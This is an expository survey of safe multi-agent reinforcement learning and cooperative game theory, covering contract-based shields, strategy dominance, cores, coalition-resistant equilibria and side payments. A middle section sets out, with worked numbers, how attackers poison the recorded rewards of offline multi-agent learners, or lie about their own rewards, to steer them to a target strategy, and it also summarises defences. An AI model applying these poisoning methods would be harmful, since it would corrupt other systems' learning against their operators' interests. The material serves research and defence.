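Shields become harder to build when each agent needs its own. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a simple example, which can be pictured as two robots at a narrow doorway. Each robot can enter or wait, and the only unsafe outcome is both entering. A central shield blocks just that combination. But a shield that controls one robot and has no information about the other's choice has to block "enter" in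 case the other robot enters too, so with two such shields neither robot ever gets through.

In June 2026, Adalat and colleagues published a solution in which a contract gives each agent its own obligation. If the second robot must always wait, the first robot's shield can safely let the first robot enter. A program checks that the obligations together imply the global rule. It then looks for a set of permitted actions for each agent such that every combination of permitted actions meets all the obligations.

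The agents may rely on each other's obligations in a circle, and this is sound because the program checks the whole contract at once. The agents start in a safe state, and every combination of actions that their shields allow leads to another safe state, so no obligation can be the first to fail.

A program prepares a library of certified contracts before training. During training, a selection rule tries them in turn and favours those that have recently earned the team the most reward. The rule switches contracts only between episodes, so safety doesn't depend on which one it picks. If some contract in the library allows the best safe strategy, the shields don't rule that strategy out, though Adalat and colleagues don't prove that the agents will find it.

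Their Pressure Plate environment shows why contracts help. Two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Without a contract, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, since either holder might walk off. A contract that forbids the holders to leave early lets the runner go through.

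Adalat and colleagues tested six environments, with three training runs of a million steps for each setting:

| Environment | Safety rule | Can ordinary separate shields enforce it? | Contracts considered | Contracts certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Cars keep a safe gap | Yes | 12,001 | 22 |
| Flatland | Trains never deadlock | Yes | 4,097 | 337 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempt to load food | Yes | 4,097 | 390 |
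| Connector | Agents keep reserved routes clear | No | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE | Empty robots don't block urgent loads | No | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back | No | 2 | 1 |

Where ordinary separate shields could enforce the rule, contracts earned more reward than the shields did and came close to the results of a centrally controlled team. They added no noticeable training time, apart from the time to build the library. The environments were small, mostly with two or three agents, and the number of possible contracts grows quickly with more agents and more complicated obligations.

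The safety proof also assumes that every agent obeys its shield. A compromised team member of the kind Sun and Wang study would break its obligation, and its teammates' shields might then allow actions that are no longer safe.

### How many disturbances break a strategy

Even an honest agent may not carry out the action it chose. A wheel can slip, or the wind can push a drone sideways. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, AAMAS 2026) measures how many such disturbances a strategy can withstand. Each disturbance replaces one of the agent's actions, and the strategy's breaking point is the smallest number of disturbances that makes the strategy miss its target probability.

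This measure is a middle ground between two common ways of modelling such faults. A designer who models wind as random noise can miss a place where a single gust would be fatal, while modelling it as an opponent that can act at every step may rule out every useful route. By counting disturbances, the designer can compare a short route past some trees with a longer one that stays safe after a gust or two.

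Suppose a drone must reach its destination with a probability above 0.4. Without wind, it always does. A gust near the first tree crashes it half the time and otherwise pushes it towards a second tree, where a second gust would certainly crash it. One gust therefore lowers the probability of success to 0.5, which still meets the requirement, but two lower it to 0, so the worst-case breaking point is 2.

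Grover and colleagues also define an expected breaking point, based on the average number of disturbances. In this example, the wind could be calm on 40% of flights and gust at every opportunity on the rest. The success rate would then fall to 0.4, with an average of only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 gusts per flight. The average is useful when disturbances are frequent, but it doesn't show that no single gust can break the strategy.

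Some strategies, such as a robot retrying a door until it gets through, fail only if the disturbances never stop. Grover and colleagues measure how often the disturbances must occur to make such a strategy fail.

The worst-case breaking point can be calculated by treating disturbances as moves by an opponent who has a limited number of them, and including the number left in the state. This gives an ordinary stochastic game. The most resilient strategy may need to count past disturbances, because the best route can depend on how many are still to come. For a given memoryless strategy, calculating the expected breaking point takes polynomial time, but calculating the worst-case one can be much harder.

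The paper has no experiments, and it weights every disturbance equally, whether a common slip or a rare motor failure. Its methods cover only games in which agents take turns, so they don't yet apply to the hospital corridor, where the robots all move at once.

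## What does it mean for a strategy or an outcome to dominate another?

A coalition often has several strategies that secure the same guarantee, and some may be better than others. Game theorists compare them by asking whether one dominates another. They also use "dominate" to compare outcomes, and the two uses can favor opposite choices. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting dominates cooperating because it earns more whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But the outcome in which both cooperate dominates the one in which both defect, because both agents prefer it and together they can bring it about.

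### Dominance between strategies

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more against everything the other agents might do. It weakly dominates the other if it never earns less and earns more in at least one case. A strategy is dominant if it dominates every alternative.

In a stochastic game, the comparison has to hold from every state and against every counter-strategy, including those that depend on past play. If u_s(σ, τ) is the expected total from state s, then σ weakly dominates σ′ if

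$$u_s(\sigma,\tau) \ge u_s(\sigma',\tau) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every counter-strategy } \tau$$

and the left side is larger for at least one s and τ. For strict dominance, it has to be larger for all of them.

Few strategies are dominant. Defecting is dominant in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but always defecting isn't dominant if the game is repeated forever. Against an agent that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move, always defecting earns 14 in total when γ = 0.9, while always cooperating earns 30.

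A dominant strategy always secures the guarantee. It does at least as well as any alternative against each counter-strategy, so its worst result can't be lower than the alternative's worst result. The reverse is false:

| | Opponent picks left | Opponent picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strategy 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both strategies guarantee 1, the most any strategy can guarantee here, but strategy 2 weakly dominates strategy 1. Comparing worst cases doesn't show this because the opponent's most damaging reply to strategy 2 is left, where both strategies give the same payoff.

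In longer games, this waste often follows an opponent's mistake. A strategy can secure the guarantee from the start and still play badly in states the opponent would only enter by blundering. Solving Shapley's equation in every state prevents this, since the solution also secures the guarantee from each new state, but it can still leave ties like the one in the table.

### Admissible strategies

A strategy is admissible if no other strategy weakly dominates it. To refine worst-case play, a coalition can first find all the strategies that secure its guarantee and then choose an admissible one among them.

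In a one-round game, a second linear programme is enough to find a mix that secures the guarantee and is not weakly dominated. Among the mixes that secure the guarantee, it finds the one with the highest average result against an opponent who picks every action equally often. A strategy that weakly dominated this mix would also secure the guarantee, and its average would be higher because it would earn at least as much against every action and more against at least one. No such strategy can exist, because the chosen mix already has the highest average.

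Admissibility alone provides little safety. If one strategy always earns 1 and another earns either 0 or 5 depending on the opponent, neither dominates the other, so the second is admissible even though it guarantees only 0.

Yilmaz, Kulkarni and Topcu (2025), in *Dynamic Coalitions in Games on Graphs with Preferences over Temporal Goals*, extend admissibility to games without chance in which each agent ranks a set of goals. Before every round, a leader announces a coalition and its members' actions, while agents outside it follow their own admissible strategies. The paper shows that a strategy is admissible if it guarantees the best goals the agent can guarantee. This is consistent with the table above if "admissible" excludes only strictly dominated strategies, meaning those that some alternative beats whatever the other agents do. Such an alternative would have a better worst case, so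 strict dominance can never rule out a strategy that already has the best possible worst case.

### Making a strategy look dominant

An agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to predict what the others will do, whereas an agent in a Nash equilibrium relies on them to play their equilibrium strategies. This makes dominance attractive to anyone who wants to steer agents without knowing how they reason.

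Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from a fixed record of past play. An attacker alters the recorded rewards before the agents see them, so that a joint strategy of the attacker's choice looks dominant to every agent. For each agent i, the target action aᵢ* has to beat every other action aᵢ by a margin ι, in every state s and at every step, whatever the others do at that step:

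$$Q_i(s,a_i^*,a_{-i}) \ge Q_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) + \iota$$

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' actions, and Qᵢ is agent i's expected total if everyone follows the target strategy from the next step on. This condition is weaker than dominance against every counter-strategy. For example, always defecting meets it in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, even though it does badly against an agent that copies its opponent's previous move. The learners therefore have to avoid dominated actions and expect the others to avoid them later.

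The attacker doesn't need to know which algorithms such learners use. Many algorithms allow for errors in their estimates, so the attacker makes the target strategy dominant in every game that is plausible given the altered record. But if the record lacks even one joint action in one state at one step, some learners can escape the attack.

The attack can also require a large total change to the rewards. Suppose a record contains each outcome of a one-round prisoner's dilemma once, and an attacker wants to make cooperation look dominant. For each agent, the rewards have to change by slightly more than 3 in total, to close a gap of 2 when the other agent cooperates and a gap of 1 when it defects. Closing the first gap is enough to make mutual cooperation look like an equilibrium. The difference between what the two goals require grows quickly with the number of agents. If there are twelve agents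 with three actions each, each agent faces 177,147 combinations of the others' actions, and in the worst case the attacker has to change that agent's reward for every combination, in every state and at every step. Wu and colleagues attribute this exponential growth to assuming so little about the learners. A large team isn't necessarily safe, though, because an attacker who knows more about the learners can aim for an ordinary equilibrium instead.

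Wu and colleagues pointed out that a benevolent designer could use the same method to improve cooperation. They knew of no defences for this setting and called for work on them.

### Later work on poisoning and misinformation

In McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, the attacker is one of the players and lies about its own rewards, which the victim can't check. Here is their example, with the victim's reward first in each cell:

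| | Attacker picks left | Attacker picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Victim picks up | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| Victim picks down | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Left is never worse for the attacker than right, so a victim who knows the true rewards expects left and chooses down, and the attacker gets 0. If the attacker persuades the victim that it prefers right, the victim chooses up, and the attacker then chooses left and gets 5. The lie works because the victim assumes that its opponent won't play a dominated strategy. A victim who ignored the claim and chose between up and down by tossing a fair coin would average 0.5 whatever the attacker did, so playing for the guarantee protects it from the lie.

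Some environments are inherently hard to poison. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for a single learner whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. The test checks whether an attacker could make a target strategy best by a positive margin without changing the rewards along that strategy's path. Because actions share features, making one action look worse may also make the target look worse. If the test finds no suitable change, any successful attack needs a budget that grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even against a learner with no special defences. In experiments with linear approximations of more complex environments, the test correctly predicted which were vulnerable, but there is no proof that its results carry over to the original environments.

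*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies how to defend several agents that learn from comparisons between pairs of recorded episodes. An attacker may arbitrarily corrupt a fraction ε of the records. If the clean data cover every relevant direction of the feature space, the learned strategies come close to an equilibrium, with an error from corruption roughly proportional to ε. If the data cover only an equilibrium and the ways a single agent could deviate from it, the error bound is proportional to √ε, so reducing corruption from 4% to 1% only halves the bound. The methods behind both results take too long to compute in practice. A faster method keeps the √ε bound but is designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium, a shared random plan from which no agent gains by opting out in advance.

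### Domination through a coalition

The second kind of domination compares outcomes, each a list of what every agent gets. In *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments* (Aumann, 1961), outcome x dominates outcome y through a coalition if every member gets more in x than in y and the coalition can achieve its members' part of x. The core is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates. Aumann credits Gillies with the first explicit definition of the core.

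The core can be empty. Suppose any two of three agents can guarantee themselves a total of 1 and divide it as they like, while all three together also have only 1 to share. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the shares in some proposal. For no pair to dominate it, the proposal has to satisfy

$$x_1+x_2\ge 1,\qquad x_1+x_3\ge 1,\qquad x_2+x_3\ge 1$$

Adding these inequalities gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the three agents would need at least 1.5 to share. With only 1, some pair can always do better than the proposed split. If agents 1 and 2 each take 0.5, agent 3 can offer agent 2 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Agent 1, who now gets nothing, can offer agent 3 an equal split. That leaves agent 2 with nothing and a reason to make the next offer. With exactly 1.5 to share, the core contains only one outcome, in which each agent gets 0.5.

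Dividing a total isn't essential to the problem. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, give a three-agent game in which the agents' choices of heads or tails lead from a starting state to one of three others, where play stays forever. Every agent gets −1 per step in the starting state, so all three want to leave it. Wherever they go, some pair could have forced a state that both its members prefer:

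| Final state | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Who could force something better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 | 0 | Agents 2 and 3 could force blue |
| Blue | 0 | 2 | 1 | Agents 1 and 3 could force yellow |
| Yellow | 1 | 0 | 2 | Agents 1 and 2 could force red |

Gutierrez and colleagues also prove that the core is never empty in games without chance if each agent has a single goal that it either achieves or doesn't. The proof starts with any outcome. If some group of losers can guarantee all its members' goals, they switch to the strategies that do so. The other agents can no longer stop them from winning, so members of this group have no reason to join another. Any later group must come from the remaining losers, so the process ends after at most as many rounds as there are agents. This argument fails in the red, blue and yellow game because an agent who gets 1 may still want 2.

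### The alpha and beta cores

What a coalition can achieve depends on what it knows about the strategy chosen by the complement, the players outside the coalition. In Aumann's alpha version (the maxmin order), the coalition commits first and needs one strategy that gives every member at least its target, whatever the complement does. In the beta version (the minmax order), the complement commits first, and the coalition may answer each of the complement's strategies with a different one.

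Aumann assumes that both sides have shared randomness, which makes maxmin and minmax equal for a coalition's total. But here each member has its own target, and von Neumann's theorem covers only a single number. In Aumann's example, agents 1 and 2 choose a row together and agent 3 chooses a column. Each cell shows the rewards of agents 1 and 2:

| | Agent 3 picks left | Agent 3 picks right |
|---|---|---|
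| Agents 1 and 2 pick up | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Agents 1 and 2 pick down | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |

If agent 3 commits first, the pair can secure 0 each by answering left with down and right with up. If agent 3 plays left with probability q, the pair can play up with probability 1 − q, and each member still averages 0. But if the pair commits first and plays up with probability p, agent 3 can hold agent 2 to −p by playing left, or agent 1 to −(1 − p) by playing right. The most the pair can then guarantee both members is −0.5 each, at p = 0.5. An agreement that gave them −0.25 each would therefore be dominated through this pair in the beta sense but not in the alpha sense. The pair's total is 0 in every cell, so this difference would disappear if one member could transfer payoff to the other.

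A coalition that can achieve something by committing first can also achieve it by replying. The beta version therefore lets coalitions dominate more outcomes, so the beta core lies inside the alpha core. Aumann thought beta might be the more significant version. He showed that the beta core contains exactly the payoffs of outcomes that no group would abandon if the same game were repeated forever. In a repeated game, a coalition can see how the others are punishing it and adapt.

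The alpha core can make agreements look more stable than they are, because a coalition that plans for the worst case underestimates what it could gain by breaking away. Assuming the worst is cautious when a coalition is protecting itself, but it leads an assessor to underestimate the risk that a harmful group will break an agreement.

Gutierrez and colleagues give an example with an implausible threat. Agent 1 achieves its goal if both agents pick a, and agent 2 achieves its goal if agent 1 picks a and agent 2 picks b. If agent 1 picks b, neither succeeds. The outcome in which both pick a is in the alpha core, because agent 1 could respond to a deviation by picking b. But this would not help agent 1, and if agent 2 didn't deviate after all, it would make agent 1 fail. Gutierrez and colleagues therefore define a "strong core" that counts a punishment only if everyone who was winning before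 the deviation still wins. This rules out the outcome in which both pick a. The strong core is always nonempty in games with up to three agents, but a computer search found a four-agent game where it is empty.

### Domination in a later state

An outcome can be undominated at the start of a stochastic game and dominated later, because the agents' options change with the state. Suppose a pharmacy robot and a kitchen robot meet in the corridor twice. When one robot gives way, it loses 1 and the other gains 3, and a robot that refuses to give way gets at least 0. They agree that the pharmacy robot will give way now and the kitchen robot at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the agreement is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 to the pharmacy robot and 3 − 0.9 × 1 = 2.1 to the kitchen robot.

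At the start, neither robot can do better alone, and no other plan is better for both. But by the second meeting, the kitchen robot has already had its benefit. Keeping the agreement would now lower its payoff by 1 compared with refusing, so the kitchen robot alone can dominate the agreed outcome by refusing.

Every other plan is also dominated at one meeting or the other. If the kitchen robot isn't going to return the favour, the pharmacy robot does better by refusing at the start. If both refuse, they get 0 each, which the pair can dominate at the start with the original agreement. A single coalition's guarantee doesn't have this problem if the coalition follows the solution to Shapley's equation.

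Kranich, Perea and Peters (2005), in *Core concepts for Dynamic TU Games*, distinguish several versions of the core by what counts as a profitable deviation. Coalitions can break away only at the beginning in the classical core, but at any stage in the strong sequential core. The robots' agreement is in the classical core but not in the strong sequential core. The classical version fits if the agents can bind themselves in advance, for example because their designers have built the agreement into both robots. Habis and Herings (2009), in *Cooperation Under Incomplete Contracting*, compare such versions for agents who can't make every binding commitment they would like.

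Repetition can make an agreement last. If the robots take turns giving way forever, and a refusal ends the arrangement, the robot whose turn it is loses 1 now and gains 3 at the next step, and then the pattern repeats. Keeping the agreement is worth more than refusing whenever the discount factor γ is above 1/3. *The Strong Sequential Core for Stationary Cooperative Games* proves a more general result for games in which chance alone decides the state at each date. If the games in the different states meet certain balance conditions and γ is close enough to 1, some outcome is undominated at every moment.

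In most stochastic games, though, the agents' own actions affect the state, so breaking an agreement can change what happens afterwards. Lehrer and Scarsini (2012), in *On the Core of Dynamic Cooperative Games*, study a related case, in which what coalitions can earn depends on how earlier gains were divided. A coalition considering leaving must account for the new game its departure would create. If the kitchen robot could use its first free passage to take permanent control of the bay, it would no longer need the pharmacy robot's cooperation, and it might break the agreement even with a discount factor close to 1.

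## Which agreements hold when groups of agents can break them together?

An outcome is outside the core if some coalition could guarantee all its members more, however the other agents responded. A group may not need so strong a guarantee to break an agreement, because the other agents will still keep it if they don't notice in time or can't change their strategies. An agreement here means a set of strategies, one per agent, and a deviation is a change of strategy by one or more agents.

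Nash equilibrium rules out only profitable deviations by a single agent. *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2023) gives an example in which three pirates share 300 coins. Each pirate either cooperates or defects. If exactly two defect, they overpower the third and take 150 coins each. In every other case, each pirate gets 100. When all three cooperate, none gains by defecting alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But any two would gain 50 coins each by defecting together.

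### Strong equilibrium

Aumann's *Acceptable Points in General Cooperative n-Person Games*, published in 1959 and reprinted in 2025, introduced a stricter standard called strong equilibrium. An agreement meets it if no coalition of any size can make all its members better off by deviating while the other agents keep to the agreement.

The pirates do have a strong equilibrium, in which all three defect and each still gets 100 coins. A pirate who switches to cooperating leaves exactly two defectors and gets nothing. If two pirates switch strategies while the third keeps defecting, they get at most 200 coins between them, so they can't both gain. So two agreements can give everyone the same payoff even though a group can gain by breaking only one of them.

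Many games have no strong equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can gain by defecting from any agreement that includes some cooperation, and both agents gain if they switch together from mutual defection to cooperation. Repeating a game can make a strong equilibrium possible. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (Aumann, 1960) describes the main theorem of Aumann's earlier paper as a link between the payoffs that coalitions would accept in a single game and the average payoffs of strong equilibria when the game is repeated.

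### Deviations that would fall apart

If two agents can't make binding commitments, each would immediately defect from a deal to cooperate. The possibility of such a deal therefore seems an odd reason to reject mutual defection. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) assumes that agents can discuss their strategies freely but can't make binding commitments. Under its definition, a group's deviation can upset an agreement only if the group's members would stick to that deviation.

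Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, call an agreement coalition-proof if no group has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. They define self-enforcing deviations starting with single agents, whose deviations are always self-enforcing. A larger group's deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of that smaller group's members.

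By this standard, mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof, but the agreement between three cooperating pirates is not. Two pirates who defected together would both keep defecting, because if either went back to cooperating, her share would fall from 150 coins to 100.

Coalition-proof equilibria don't always exist either. Moreno and Wooders show this with a version of the one-round matching game in which agent 3 wins whenever agents 1 and 2 lose. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, including the one where each agent flips a separate coin, agents 1 and 2 can gain by switching together to a fixed side. Neither would then want to switch away, so no Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof.

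A shared coin solves the problem by letting agents 1 and 2 choose a side together, while agent 3 tosses its own coin. No coalition can improve on this agreement, because the pair can't beat a fair coin and agent 3 has nothing to gain from working with either of them. So without shared randomness, a team may lose part of its guarantee, and there may also be no stable agreement. But shared randomness doesn't always create a stable agreement. Even with it, the prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium, and Moreno and Wooders give another game with no coalition-proof equilibrium.

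Coalition-proofness is a weak protection against groups whose members have no reason to betray each other. If one company owns both prisoners and collects their combined payoff, the pair will keep a deal to cooperate even without a contract. An assessor who doesn't know whether agents share an owner or run the same program should use the stricter standard.

### Rewarding betrayal

Designers can also change the game to give a coalition's members a reason to betray each other. Geffner and Tennenholtz give the pirates a third action, "betray". If two pirates plan to defect and one betrays the other, the traitor takes all 300 coins. If both betray, they kill each other and the third pirate gets everything. Each would rather have 300 coins than 150, so neither can trust the other, and the agreement to cooperate holds.

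This makes cooperation a semi-strong equilibrium. A group's deviation breaks such an agreement only if it benefits every member and no member would then gain by changing its own strategy again. Geffner and Tennenholtz prove that designers can turn any Nash equilibrium of a one-round game with bounded payoffs into a semi-strong one by adding suitable actions.

If the agreement gives each agent a fixed action, one extra action called "report" is enough:

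| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| One agent reports, and another has broken the agreement | The reporter gets 1 more than the game's highest payoff, and those who broke the agreement get 1 less than its lowest |
| One agent reports, and nobody has broken the agreement | The reporter gets 1 less than the lowest payoff |
| Several agents report | They all get 1 less than the lowest payoff, as does anyone else who broke the agreement |

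Agents who keep the agreement always get their usual payoff. A group can therefore gain by breaking it only if no member reports the others, but then each member would gain even more by reporting them.

If the agreement requires agents to randomise, a single action doesn't reveal whether an agent has broken it. Geffner and Tennenholtz instead let agents bet on what the others will do. An agent that wins its bet is rewarded at the expense of the agent it predicted, so if a group deviates predictably, its members can bet against each other.

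Geffner and Tennenholtz note that designers could even bluff about the added actions, because nobody uses them as long as the agreement holds. But the agents must believe that the designers can recognise a deviation and would pay the reward. Rewards also won't make agents betray each other if a single owner collects all their payoffs.

### Hijacked and faulty agents

A coalition's members don't all have to gain from what it does. One agent might take control of others, threaten them or pay them. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, therefore define an agreement σ as k-resilient if no coalition C of up to k agents can deviate in a way that benefits even one member:

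$$u_i(\sigma_C,\sigma_{-C}) \ge u_i(\tau_C,\sigma_{-C}) \quad \text{for every } C \text{ with } |C|\le k,\ \text{every } \tau_C \text{ and every } i\in C$$

Here τ_C is any other joint strategy for the coalition, and σ₋C is what the other agents do under the agreement. This is Nash equilibrium when k = 1.

The agreement in which all three pirates defect is a strong equilibrium, so no group of pirates can break it in a way that benefits every member. But it isn't 2-resilient, because one pirate can gain by controlling another. If pirate 1 hijacks pirate 2 and makes her cooperate, exactly two defectors remain, and pirate 1 gets 150 coins, a gain of 50. Pirate 2 loses 100, so pirate 1 couldn't profitably bribe her to cooperate.

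Resilience protects an agreement from agents who deviate for gain, but agents may also deviate for reasons the designers didn't foresee. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives the example of agents at a bargaining table. If all stay, each gets 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition can gain by leaving, but if even one agent leaves because it crashes or misunderstands the game, everyone who stays gets 0 instead of 2.

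An agreement is t-immune if no agent that keeps to it is worse off when up to t others deviate in any way. Staying at the table is k-resilient for every k but not even 1-immune. An agreement that is both k-resilient and t-immune is (k, t)-robust, and Nash equilibrium is the (1, 0) case. For any other values of k and t, a game may have no (k, t)-robust agreement.

A well-designed protocol can sometimes provide an agreement that holds even when groups of agents can break it together. Abraham and colleagues study agents who each hold one share of a secret and must pool a certain number of shares to read it. Each agent wants to learn the secret and might prefer that the others don't, so it is tempted to collect their shares and withhold its own.

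In their protocol, a trusted mediator sends out new shares every round. The shares usually encode a dummy, but with a small probability they encode the real secret, and nobody can tell which until the shares are pooled. If anyone withholds a share, everyone stops for good. Suppose learning the secret along with everyone else is worth 1, learning it alone is worth 4, and not learning it is worth 0. If one round in five is real, the agents need five rounds on average to learn the secret. Withholding is then worth at most 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, which is less than the 1 from continuing honestly. The argument also holds for coalitions, provided their members don't hold enough shares to read the secret alone.

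### Replacing the mediator

A trusted mediator makes robust agreements easier, but finding one may be difficult. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) work out when agents can get the same result by exchanging messages among themselves. The table below gives the main conditions for n agents. Its last column assumes two possible colluders (k = 2) and one faulty agent (t = 1).

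| What the agents have | Condition | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels | n > 3k + 3t | 10 |
| Private channels, known payoffs and a way to punish deviators | n > 2k + 3t | 8 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 6 |
| Cryptography and a trusted register of digital keys | n > k + t | 4 |

Agents that use cryptography in place of a mediator can only approximate it, so those who deviate may still gain a small amount. Outside these limits, some agreements need a real mediator.

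Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results shift the need for trust instead of removing it. In the last row, for example, the agents have to trust whoever keeps the register. All the conditions depend on counting agents correctly. If one operator can register ten agents under different names, an agreement that is safe from two colluders offers little protection from that operator.

### Keeping the temptation small

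If no agreement is completely safe from groups, designers can look for the one that groups have the least to gain by breaking. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium Beyond Unilateral Deviation*, call this the minimum average-strong equilibrium, or MASE:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{C,\,\hat a_C}\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\bigl[u_i(\hat a_C,a_{-C})-u_i(a)\bigr]$$

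Here π is a shared random plan that assigns a probability to every joint action a. A coalition C may leave the plan and play fixed actions â_C while everyone else continues to follow it. The plan is chosen to minimize the largest gain per member that any coalition can get by leaving. If that gain is zero or less, no coalition can increase its members' total payoff by leaving this plan, even if the members can share their payoffs.

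Some plan always minimizes the largest gain, because that gain changes continuously with the plan's probabilities and the set of possible plans is closed and bounded. A strong equilibrium may not exist, because it requires the largest gain to be zero and the minimum can be higher.

Liu and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
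| Agent 1 cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Agent 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

The best plan is to toss a fair coin to decide which agent cooperates and which defects, so each averages 0.5. An agent that always defects averages 0.6, because it gets 0.2 half the time and 1 the other half. If both always cooperate, they also get 0.6 each. No coalition can therefore gain more than 0.1 per member.

| Plan | Most an agent can gain alone | Most the pair can gain per member |
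|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0.4 |
| Coin toss | 0.1 | 0.1 |

No other plan does better. Let q be the probability that exactly one agent defects. The average amount an agent would gain by always defecting on its own, plus the amount the pair would gain per member by always cooperating, is 0.4 − 0.2q. This sum is never below 0.2, so at least one of these gains is 0.1 or more.

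The gain from deviating is 0.1 only for agents who decide whether to deviate before they learn the result of the toss. An agent that learns it must cooperate knows that the other will defect, so it expects 0 and could get 0.2 by defecting too. The plan works best if the agents hand control to a device before the toss, because an agent that acts for itself afterwards can gain twice as much by deviating.

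### What the calculation costs

For a small game, the MASE can be found by solving a linear programme with one variable for each joint action. With 20 agents and three actions each, that programme would have about 3.5 billion variables. Liu and colleagues prove that in games with a compact description, finding even an approximate MASE is NP-hard, including when only single agents can deviate. A plan from which no single agent gains by opting out in advance is easier to find, because any such plan will do, whereas a MASE has to be the best of all plans.

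The difficulty depends on how the agents' payoffs are connected. In a graph of these connections, each agent is a point, and two agents are connected if some agent's payoff depends on both their actions. The graph's treewidth measures how far it is from being a tree. If the agents are in a line and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and its predecessor's, the treewidth is 1. If all n agents can affect a common payoff, the treewidth is n − 1.

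Liu and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of coalitions considered and with A^(w+1), where A is the number of actions per agent and w is the treewidth. With three actions, A^(w+1) is 9 for the line of agents and about 10 billion for a treewidth of 20. Under a standard assumption about hard problems, no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth with treewidth. The number of coalitions is a separate obstacle. Among 100 agents, there are 5,050 coalitions of one or two members, but about 10³⁰ of any size.

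In tests on the prisoner's dilemma, standard learning algorithms converged to mutual defection, which gives a total payoff of 0.4, compared with 1 under the MASE. Liu and colleagues also tested larger random games where agents interact in pairs. As the number of agents grew, coalitions of one or two agents could gain more by deviating from the outcomes that standard learning reached.

All these results are about one-shot games. A stochastic game can be treated as one if each agent chooses its whole strategy at the start, but there are usually far too many strategies to list. The temptation to break an agreement may also be small at the start and large later, as with the robot whose turn it is to return a favour.

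### Paying agents to cooperate

If agents can pay each other, they can also make agreements last by choosing the actions that earn the most in total and compensating those who do badly out of it. Chen and colleagues study how large these side payments should be in a stochastic game, starting from what each coalition could threaten to do if talks failed.

A coalition's threat power is the largest amount by which it can guarantee to beat its complement, when the complement tries to prevent this:

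$$\delta(C)=\max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\;\Bigl[\sum_{i\in C}u_i(\sigma,\tau)-\sum_{j\notin C}u_j(\sigma,\tau)\Bigr]$$

For the coalition of all agents, δ is the highest total they can earn together. Unlike a guarantee, threat power increases when a coalition becomes able to hurt others. If an agent can give up 1 unit of its reward to destroy 5 units of another's, its threat power may rise by 4 even though its guarantee doesn't rise.

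The Harsanyi–Shapley value turns threat powers into a payoff for each agent. With n agents, agent i gets

$$V_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{C\ni i}\binom{n-1}{|C|-1}^{-1}\delta(C)$$

For each coalition size, the formula averages the threat power of all coalitions of that size that include agent i, and then it averages these results over the sizes. With two agents, agent 1 gets half of their joint total plus half of agent 1's threat power, and agent 2 gets half of the total minus that same amount. If they can earn 10 together and agent 1's threat power is 2, agent 1 gets (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and agent 2 gets (10 − 2)/2 = 4.

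Neither agent gets less than its own guarantee. Suppose agent 1 can guarantee itself g and the joint total is at most M. If agent 1 plays the strategy that secures g, agent 2 gets at most M − g. Agent 1 is then ahead by at least 2g − M, so its value is at least (M + (2g − M))/2 = g.

Groups have no such protection. In the earlier game with an empty core, where any two of the three agents can take the whole total of 1, the Harsanyi–Shapley value gives each agent one third by symmetry. Any pair could then raise its combined share from two thirds to 1 by leaving, so the agents still need something to hold them to the agreement.

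### Threats that last one step or forever

A conflict in a stochastic game could last any number of steps, so a threat can be measured in more than one way. Chen and colleagues define two values. For HS-S, each coalition fights its complement for the whole game, and the formula combines the resulting threat powers. For Coco-S, a conflict lasts one step, after which everyone returns to the agreement. Coco-S therefore applies the formula separately in each state, to payoffs that include the agreed values of the next states, much as Shapley's equation does.

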